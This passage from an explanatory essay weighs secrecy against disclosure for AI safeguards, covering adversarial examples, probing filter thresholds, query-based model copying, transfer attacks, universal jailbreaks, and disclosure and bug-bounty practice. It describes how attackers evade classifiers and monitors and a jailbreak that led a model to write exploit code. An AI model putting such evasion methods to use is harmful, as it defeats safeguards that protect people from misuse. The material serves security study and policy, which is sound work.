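The $\lambda$ cancels, so attackers do exactly as well as they would with open code. For example, if $K$ is 1, testing lasts 10,000 hours and $\lambda$ is 5, attackers find a flaw in open code about every 10,000 hours. With closed code, the same testing achieves only as much as 2,000 hours of testing open code, so an attacker who could read the code would find a flaw every 2,000 hours. But attackers who can't read it take five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again.

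The cancellation occurs only if neither the testers nor the attackers can see the code. If testers can see it and attackers can't, the attackers' success rate drops to $K/(\lambda t)$, and secrecy helps by the full factor of $\lambda$. Anderson argues that software companies don't normally get this benefit, even though their employees can read the code, because employees do only a small part of the testing. A few dozen employees may work on a product for months, but tens of thousands of outsiders then try it without the code, and their effort soon far outweighs the employees' even if $\lambda$ is as large as 100.

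This reply may not hold for AI. A developer can now set large numbers of AI agents to attack its own model, with full access to the weights and safeguards, and those agents might do more useful testing than all the customers combined. Most customers aren't trying to break anything, and those who succeed may not report it. If insiders do most of the effective testing, secrecy about the safeguards is more useful than the theorem implies. But Anderson says that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or students in search of glory, and a developer's own agents may miss the same flaws it does.

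The theorem also assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that testers find them at random, and that programmers fix them immediately. Anderson didn't think real systems met these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics, by which all well-behaved types of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, small changes in the rules made an enormous difference to what European governments earned from selling mobile-phone spectrum. Such theorems are useful because they show which departures from the ideal to look for.

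Slow repairs are one such departure, and they favour attackers when a flaw becomes public. Anderson wrote that most network attacks at the time used public flaws that already had fixes, because many users had not installed the fixes. Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a delay, is partly a response to this problem.

Flaws are also often related. The first published attack on the PIN processors led researchers to many others, but defenders may be able to block a whole family of related flaws at once. Other departures favour openness more clearly. Programmers may write better code if they know strangers will read it, which lowers $K$. Anderson's team also had long experience of vendors who kept quiet about bugs and shipped fixes only when publicity forced them to.

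Anderson offers rough evidence that these departures matter. Windows, whose code is closed, had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as the open system GNU/Linux, so by the formula it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. But both had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. He inferred that GNU/Linux made up for having fewer users with better initial code or more effective testing. That is plausible, but the number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities, so the comparison is weak evidence.

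A large stock of rare flaws favours attackers whether the system is open or closed. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws that would each take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that these include the attacker's is about one in a thousand. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, studied data on real software and could not rule out that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate for long periods, however many the programmers fix. If jailbreaks are like this, publishing them one at a time won't make a model noticeably harder to break.

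### Swire's conditions

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security at the White House, approached the problem from a different direction. In Swire (2004), *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, he set the engineers' slogan beside a military one, "loose lips sink ships", and asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his article, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. That gives four cases, to which the last column adds possible examples from AI:

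| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | How a company encrypts its customers' data |
| Military | High | Low | The exact wording that a filter fails to catch, if only the developer can fix it |
| Information sharing | High | High | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The fact that jailbreaks exist |

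Disclosure tends to help security when many third parties use a system, when nobody can inform the friendly ones without also informing the hostile ones, and when nobody can order everyone to install a defence. Secrecy works better for an army, which can identify its own people and order them to act. A company that runs a model on its own servers is more like the army, since it can change a filter for all its customers without telling them why. Once a company releases a model's weights, it is more like the maker of a popular program, which has to announce a fix publicly and hope that people install it.

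In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why secrecy protects some defences better than others. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time and may tell others where it is. Attackers can easily probe most computer defences thousands of times and share what they learn. The defender's best response is to fill in old pits and dig new ones unpredictably, so that every attack is like a first attack.

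Hidden cameras are different, because a trespasser can walk past one without learning that it exists. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights the article's point that secrecy helps the defender a great deal in surveillance. AI developers use both kinds of defence. A filter that refuses a request is like a pit, because the attacker sees the refusal and can rephrase. Monitoring that quietly flags an account for later review is closer to a camera, so hiding its details should stay useful for longer.

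The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. As quoted in Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, Swire answered that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. The same difference separates a model behind an API, where the company can close an account after a few suspicious requests, from one whose weights are public.

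Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) says that one way to frame his paper is to ask how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises beyond cryptography. A footnote in the 2001 draft suggests a limit. Ciphers can be public because some of them are very strong. If mathematicians learned to break them all, hiding and deception would become more important again. Safeguards on AI models are arguably in that position already, since none is nearly as strong as a good cipher. This is a respectable argument for keeping some details secret for now, but a developer who does so is relying on secrecy and should expect trouble when the details leak.

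### Which parts of an AI system behave like keys

A developer who accepts Kerckhoffs's principle still needs to know which of its secrets are keys and which are parts of the design. A good key is small and quick to replace, and replacing it makes the old one useless. It also has too many possible values for an attacker to find it by trial and error.

**Weights** are secret at most leading companies, but they fail nearly every other part of this test. They are enormous, and a new set may take months of training. Replacing them also doesn't undo a theft. If a spy steals the key to a cipher, the correspondents can change it so that the spy can't read tomorrow's messages, but a thief who has copied a model's weights can keep running that model forever. Weights are closer to the asset being protected than to a key that protects it, so Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to publish them. It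 does suggest that the protection around them, such as encryption and login systems, should hold up against a thief who fully understands how it works.

**System prompts** look much more like keys, because an employee can rewrite one in minutes. A system prompt is the text a developer or business puts before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. The model has to read this text to follow it, though, and users have often got models to repeat it. A replacement must also contain most of the same instructions, so a leaked copy stays informative, whereas an old cipher key reveals nothing about a new one. It is safer to write a system prompt on the assumption that users will read it, and to keep passwords out of it. A company may still want to hide the text from competitors. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article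 in which Swire treats that motive separately from security.

**Filter thresholds** give an attacker even fewer possibilities to search. A filter might score each request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it seems, and block everything above 0.8. The developer can change that threshold in seconds, but it has too few useful values to be a good key, like the cipher with 26 starting points. If it is too low, the filter blocks many harmless requests, and if it is too high, the filter lets dangerous ones through. An attacker who could adjust a request's score smoothly would need only about ten tries to locate the threshold to within a thousandth, because each try halves the range. The attacker may not even need the number, since a request that scores far below any sensible threshold will pass. Keeping the threshold secret and changing it occasionally takes little effort, and it may help if the developer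 also closes the accounts of people who probe for it.

**Unpublished test questions** come closest to being keys. They are kept secret so that a model can't score well just because it saw the answers in training. The people who run the test can publish its subject, scoring rules and some sample questions, and keep only the remaining questions secret. If those leak, a new set restores the test, and the leaked set is then of little use for cheating. Replacing questions takes longer than changing a password, because experts may need weeks to write good ones. The new questions may also be harder or easier than the old. Testing a model through its developer's API creates another problem, because each question passes through the servers of the company with the most to gain from a high score.

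None of these gives a safeguard a key like a cipher's. In cryptography, the intended reader holds a secret that the enemy lacks. Someone attempting a jailbreak may be a paying customer with a valid account, and the filter has to tell him from an honest customer by what he writes. Restricted versions of models come closer to cryptography, because a login separates people the developer has vetted from everyone else. If someone steals an organisation's login for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic can cancel it and issue another, no matter how much it has published about the login system.

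## Robustness to perturbations, and whether hiding a model provides it

A filter that recognises jailbreaks from their wording is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, in this case "allow" and "block". An attacker tries to get past it by finding a small change to a dangerous request that moves it from "block" to "allow". Programs that classify images, sounds or files have the same weakness, and much of the early research concerned images, where the size of a change is easy to measure. A classifier is robust to perturbations if small changes to its input don't alter its answer. Calculation can partly answer whether secrecy can make a classifier more robust.

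### The definition

Let $f(x)$ be the class that a classifier gives to an input $x$, where $x$ is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. The classifier is robust at $x$, for changes smaller than a set size $\epsilon$, if

$$f(x+\eta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \eta \text{ with } \max_i |\eta_i| < \epsilon$$

In words, no combination of alterations changes the answer if each number changes by less than $\epsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates this with digital images, which often store each pixel in 8 bits and so lose any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not react to a difference that the file format would have discarded. But a change of about that size made GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, change its answer about a picture. An input altered to cause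 such a mistake is called an adversarial example.

The definition doesn't require the answer to be right. A filter that allows every input is perfectly robust but blocks nothing, so researchers usually report how many test inputs a classifier still gets right under attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

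The definition is harder to apply to text, because words don't vary by numerical amounts such as 0.03, and adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. It makes more sense to measure how close two texts are in meaning. A jailbreak is then a failure of robustness in which a model refuses one request but answers another that means the same thing.

### Random and chosen changes

The word "every" makes the definition hard to meet. Suppose a filter scores each input by multiplying its 100 features (the numbers that make up the input) by weights of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. The filter blocks inputs with a positive score and allows those with a negative one. One input scores 0.6, so the filter blocks it.

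Now suppose noise moves each feature up or down by 0.1 at random. Each movement shifts the score up or down by 0.01, so the shifts mostly cancel. The typical net shift is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$, which leaves the input blocked. The chance that the noise pushes the score below zero is less than one in a billion.

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can lower every feature that has a positive weight and raise every feature that has a negative one. Every change then lowers the score, for a total drop of $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4 and the filter allows the input, although no feature has moved further than it did under the noise.

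Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, with $n$ features and weights of size $m$, chosen changes of size $\epsilon$ shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size shift it by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The chosen changes therefore have about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect, which is 10 times in this example and 1,000 times for a black-and-white picture with a million pixels.

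Resistance to random changes therefore matters mostly for safety, while security depends on resistance to changes an attacker chooses. An engineer who tested the filter with random noise would conclude that it handles changes of 0.1 well. But by the definition, it is robust at this input only for changes up to 0.06, because $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.6$, the amount an attacker has to overcome.

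Experiments on real networks showed a similar gap. Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits by altering the images with changes chosen to fool it. Adding random noise during training hardly helped, and the error rate was still 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

The filter is much simpler than a modern network, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly near a given input, as the filter does everywhere. The network was less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. So the example shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

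### What hiding the signs achieves

If the developer keeps the weights secret, an attacker faces $2^{100}$ possible combinations of signs, far too many to try. But if the filter returns its score with each answer, the attacker can work out the signs one at a time, with about 100 queries in all. A cipher key also has too many combinations to try, but a good cipher doesn't reveal when part of a guess is right, because a key that is wrong in one place produces gibberish.

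The attacker doesn't even need all the signs:

| What the attacker knows | Likely shift in the score | Chance of getting past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No signs, so guesses them all | About 0.1, up or down | Less than one in a billion |
| 50 signs, and guesses the rest | About 0.5 down, give or take 0.07 | About 6% |
| 61 signs, and changes only those features | 0.61 down | Certain |
| All 100 signs | 1.0 down | Certain |

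The attacker also pays for this knowledge only once, since the same signs apply to every input the filter will ever see.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that companies selling access to hidden models were exposed to copying through queries. For a simple model with $d$ features that returns scores, $d+1$ queries are enough to recover all the weights and the constant. Using 650 queries in 70 seconds, they exactly copied a model they had trained themselves on Amazon's service. Returning only the class, without scores, made copying slower, and some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries. At the time, Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries on its own service, so 100 queries would have cost five cents and 10,000 would have cost $5.

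Keeping the signs secret therefore adds about 100 queries to the attack. This helps more if the developer limits queries or watches for suspicious ones. A cap of 50 would limit the attacker to the result in the second row of the table, and 100 nearly identical requests from one account should be easy to notice. But the attacker can open more accounts, and some honest customers also send many similar requests.

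### Defences that hid information

A deep network has no fixed list of signs, but it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Anyone with the weights can normally calculate the gradient, and an attacker can use its signs in the same way as the signs in the example.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who had the weights and knew the defence. Seven worked by making the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, but attackers could still recover the information they needed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the conditions each paper had set. With those six defences, accuracy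 under attack was 9% or less, and with several it was 0%.

The designs of these defences were public, so they weren't secret in the usual sense, but relying on them was the same mistake as relying on hidden signs. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that such a defence makes harmful changes harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. This is difficult to tell apart from real robustness, since a failed attack could mean either that no harmful change exists or that the attacker searched badly.

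Athalye and colleagues listed some warning signs. For example, something is wrong with a test if an attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, later complained that researchers were treating the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases.

The two remaining defences didn't hide the gradient, and both relied on training with adversarial examples. On a standard set of small images, one kept 47% accuracy under attack and the other 15%. The first is probably somewhat robust, but it still got more than half of the images wrong under attack.

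A mathematical proof can rule out every attack up to a given size of change, and Athalye and colleagues left two defences with such proofs out of their study. However, according to Vassilev and colleagues, formal verification takes a great deal of computation, and randomized smoothing, which gives guarantees by testing a model under noise, makes the model less accurate.

As with the signature method HAWK, outsiders could find the faults because the designs were public.

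### Attacks that carry over between models

An attacker may not need to query the hidden model. Networks with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial examples. The filter example illustrates one possible reason. Suppose the attacker trains a second filter for the same job, and it agrees with the hidden one on 90 of the 100 signs. Changes chosen against the second filter lower the hidden filter's score by 0.9 where the signs match and raise it by 0.1 where they differ. The net fall of 0.8 is enough to get through, and agreement on 81 signs would also have been enough.

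Adversarial examples can become less effective when transferred from one model to another. Goodfellow and colleagues built examples on their improved digit reader and tried them on the original, which misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% of examples built on the original itself. Examples built on the original gave the improved network an error rate of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacking it directly. Athalye and colleagues later described a transferred attack outperforming a direct one as a warning sign, so some of the improvement may have come from a less useful gradient, though the difference is small.

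Attackers can combine the two approaches by starting from a substitute model and refining the result with queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a hidden classifier. They also describe real-world cases in which knowledge of the model hardly mattered. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them with simple image edits, without calculating anything from a model. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service. A wig is a larger change than a small perturbation, but hiding the model's weights would not prevent this kind of attack either.

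Language models seem to be no exception. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) and *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) all report that defences which looked strong against fixed attacks failed once attackers could adapt. Attackers can often adapt by reading the model's replies, so keeping the designs secret would not have prevented all of these failures.

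### Where the EU and NIST place robustness

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Its Article 15 deals separately with random changes and those chosen by an attacker. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", and uses the word "robustness". Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including through adversarial examples.

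Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read robustness in the Act as covering unintentional causes and cybersecurity as covering intentional ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) instead uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. The first reading fits the Act's paragraphs better, but it leaves a gap if a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot isn't an "unauthorised third party", and the text doesn't settle whether such a customer is one.

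*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that Article 15 is about how a system behaves under interference, not preventing theft or copying of the model. This is mostly right, although paragraph 5 mentions confidentiality attacks. A company could probably count query limits and monitoring towards its duty to detect and respond to attacks. It would be harder to argue that keeping the weights secret makes a system resilient if the system fails as soon as someone probes it. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

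NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks makes a similar division, but less sharply. An excerpt, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), puts robustness under "Valid and Reliable" and defines it as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". It puts adversarial examples under "Secure and Resilient", but adds that resilience "relates to robustness" and extends to adversarial use. Vassilev and colleagues say their 2025 report adopts the framework's concepts, but they use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks. A company that calls its model "robust" could therefore mean that it works in difficult conditions, such as bad weather, or that it withstands attacks, and NIST supports both meanings.

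### Delay and cost

Secrecy makes the changes that would flip a classifier's answer take more time and effort to find, but it doesn't remove any of them. This can be valuable when an attacker gets only a few tries or when the developer uses the time well. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Secrecy fits that approach better than testing a model once and leaving it alone. But an update may delay attackers less than the developer hopes. A new filter trained for the same job on much the same data will probably share most of its signs with the old one, so old attacks may still work.

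A developer can measure how much secrecy adds to a model's robustness by testing the model twice. In the first test, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the attackers know everything about the model and its defences. In the second, they have only what a customer has. If the model withstands 40% of attacks in the first test and 90% in the second, the developer should report 40% as its robustness and treat the other 50 percentage points as protection that could disappear if the details leak or a customer keeps probing the model.

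## Vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties for AI systems

A developer that attacks its own model before release will miss some flaws, and other people will find them later. Those who mean no harm must then decide whom to tell and when. Software security researchers argued about this for decades, and AI companies have adopted many of the resulting customs, but not always the custom of eventually publishing the flaws.

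### Full, coordinated and no disclosure

Under full disclosure, the finder of a flaw publishes all the details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Users can protect themselves, for instance by switching off the program, and the maker can't pretend that nothing is wrong, but attackers get the details at the same time. Under no disclosure, the public never hears about the flaw. The finder might keep it to themselves, sell it to an attacker, or report it to the maker and promise to keep it secret. Of these, only a report to the maker is likely to get the flaw fixed.

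Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between full disclosure and no disclosure. The person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the system's maker and delays publishing it. The delay usually has a deadline, because otherwise the maker could prevent publication by extending the delay forever.

Anthropic uses AI to search for flaws in other organisations' software, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the timetable for flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027. Suppose its tools find a critical flaw in an open-source program for unpacking files. The case might go like this:

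1. A human researcher confirms the flaw. Anthropic reports it privately to the program's maintainers, labels it as found by AI, and attaches a possible fix if it has one. They have 30 days.
2. If the maintainers don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and to publish when the 30 days are up.
3. The maintainers do answer, but on day 28 they are still testing their fix. Anthropic grants them 14 more days, which moves the deadline to day 44.
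4. They release the fix on day 40, and Anthropic can tell the public that the flaw exists and that users should update.
5. Anthropic waits until about day 70 before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

For less severe flaws, the first deadline is 45 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, which may be extended by seven more. The final wait probably protects users less than it seems to, because a skilled attacker can compare the fixed program with the old one and work out what changed.

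### Evidence from ordinary software

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) tested whether publishing flaws makes companies fix them faster. It used records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes reports from finders to makers. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. For example, if a company had a 2% chance of releasing its fix on any given day, publication would raise the chance to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20. But some finders may have published because they knew a fix was close, which would make publication look more effective than it was.

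In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to work out when files exploiting particular flaws first appeared. They compared these dates with the dates on which the flaws became public. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before publication, for an average of 312 days, and in 11 cases nobody had previously known about the early attacks. Public ignorance of the flaws had not protected those victims, but after publication the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

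Both findings make sense if a few attackers use a secret flaw sparingly against chosen targets, and publication then makes it available to everyone else. But the 100,000 is the largest increase, and it starts from a very small number.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that were immediately disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The effect was larger in periods with many new flaws, when defenders were presumably busy. But the total volume of attacks was about the same, so full disclosure mostly made attacks happen earlier.

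If that is right, the delay in coordinated disclosure is worthwhile only when somebody uses it to prepare and install a fix. The other two studies suggest that the delay should also be limited, because the prospect of publication prompts companies to act and some attackers may already know about the flaw.

These studies describe attackers who mostly had to write their own code. In 2026 Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Computer Weekly, wrote that skilled people using AI can exploit old weaknesses in software "at scale and at pace". The NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of fixes for newly disclosed flaws, and has told organisations to prepare. Anthropic's timetable is consistent with this, since its deadline before 2027 was 90 days. The company also tries to stop Claude Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically because attackers can sometimes build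 an exploit from a public report or from the fix itself, as it explained after the model's launch.

This is good reason to expect less time between publication and attack, but it doesn't measure how much less. If AI helps attackers find the same flaw independently, keeping it private for long is riskier than it used to be, which favours shorter deadlines. But if AI also helps them turn published details into working attacks within hours, finders should perhaps wait longer after a fix before publishing those details. Anthropic has cut its deadline for serious flaws by two thirds but still plans to hold back details for 30 days after a fix, which seems a reasonable response to both risks.

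### What is different about jailbreaks

The case of the file-unpacking program went smoothly because its maintainers could fix the flaw, nobody else needed to fix it, and everyone agreed that it was a flaw. Each of these conditions can fail to hold for a jailbreak.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, flaws in trained models are often harder to pinpoint than flaws in ordinary software, though they can be easy to exploit. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A developer can still block a particular technique, and the events that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 show roughly what this involves.

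According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 and another model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

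The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and a variation on it might succeed more often.

Anthropic also disputed how much the jailbreak had mattered. It tested several weaker models, including one from another American company and one from China, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even its small model Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. If the company's account of its own product is accurate, a government took a model away from all its users for nearly three weeks over help that other models could also have given.

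To make such disputes less likely, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, each several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, shows how a score can change over time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

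A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score for ease of obtaining the technique, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This is sensible as a measure of present danger, but it means that a finder who publishes a flaw raises its severity rating, and a developer who persuades finders to stay quiet can get a lower rating for the same flaw in its safeguards.

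Disclosure is also harder when a jailbreak works on several developers' models. The worst jailbreaks are universal, meaning they work consistently across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If a jailbreak works on models from three companies and the finder tells only one, that company may fix its model and agree to publication, and attackers can then use the published details against the other two. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

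CERT/CC has taken reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It can tell all the affected companies at once and hold back publication while they work on fixes. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. It is too early to say how well the tool works, and it depends on AI companies choosing to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has also arranged an agreement for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

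### What AI companies accept

AI companies differ in whether they count a jailbreak as a flaw and in how they handle reports from outsiders. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies drawn from product lists by Gartner, a market-research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. About 40% of the companies had a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and another 16% had a policy for accepting reports but paid nothing. Twenty-one gave only an address or similar contact. The remaining 96 companies, or 36%, had no public channel that the researchers could find.

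Only 48 of the companies' policies mentioned AI flaws specifically. What they accepted varied a great deal by type:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that the AI system should protect | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (smuggling instructions into what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
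| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies seem most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a good reason in ordinary security, where an attack that affects only the attacker is harmless, but a poor one when the concern is misuse, because the user is the attacker and the eventual victims may never have used the product.

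Google's other reason was that a complete fix may be infeasible, and OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report somewhat supports their view. The report seems to have been useful, even though the classifier didn't make Fable 5 immune.

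Piao and colleagues classed 46 of the companies as "proactive", though most were less welcoming than that label suggests. Twenty-nine only added AI products or flaws to a list in their existing policy, sometimes to exclude them. Eight others, including OpenAI at the time, kept AI issues out of their reward programme but offered a separate, unpaid reporting channel. Only nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, treated AI flaws as a distinct subject and gave researchers real guidance, and seven of those explicitly encouraged reports. Of the other companies, 115 had policies that didn't address AI, and 103 either had no reporting channel or refused all AI reports.

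Policies also lagged behind research. Tramèr and colleagues published their attack for copying hidden models in 2016, but no company said it accepted reports of such copying until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Payment was less of a problem. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same price list as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

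A company's written policy doesn't always match what it does. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed some anyway. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address for model issues, with partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. The company may have been disorganised. But legal scholars have warned that developers may avoid documenting risks because someone could later use the records to sue them, and ignoring an email creates less of a record than investigating it.

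### How bounties for safeguards work

A bounty for jailbreaks has to define success, which is harder than for ordinary flaws, as OpenAI's first attempt shows. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) describes a 2022 contest in which OpenAI asked the public for feedback on problematic answers from ChatGPT. A panel picked 20 winners from 1,500 entries, and each winner got $500 in credit for OpenAI's services. The contest turned up some more examples of known kinds of problem, but one researcher thought that none of the entries had taught OpenAI much, and blamed this mainly on how the company had set up the contest.

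Newer programmes set a narrower target. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, participants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five set questions about biology, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. The first person to do it would get $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. Such a target makes it easy to tell whether someone has won, but a method that needs a long conversation, or works on only four of the questions, doesn't count as a full success even though it might be enough for an attacker.

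In July OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. If accepted, they must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal what they learn.

OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, but jailbreaks are outside its scope. It covers, among other things, hidden text that hijacks someone else's AI agent and makes it leak data or do harm, provided the hijacking works at least half the time. SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $7,500. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, so a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix is unlikely to qualify.

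Anthropic has separate arrangements for weapons and for hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who compare them with OpenAI's, quote terms that make the differences fairly stark:

| Programme | Who can take part | Payment | What participants may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Nothing, since the NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
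| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Rewards for successful reports | Nothing without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

Anthropic opened its hacking programme after the export controls, and participants may also report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this programme is more open than the one for weapons because of pressure from the government. That may be part of the reason, but the subject probably matters too, because software makers can fix a vulnerability that a jailbroken model has found, whereas nobody can change the chemistry that makes a weapon work.

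### What the bounties have found

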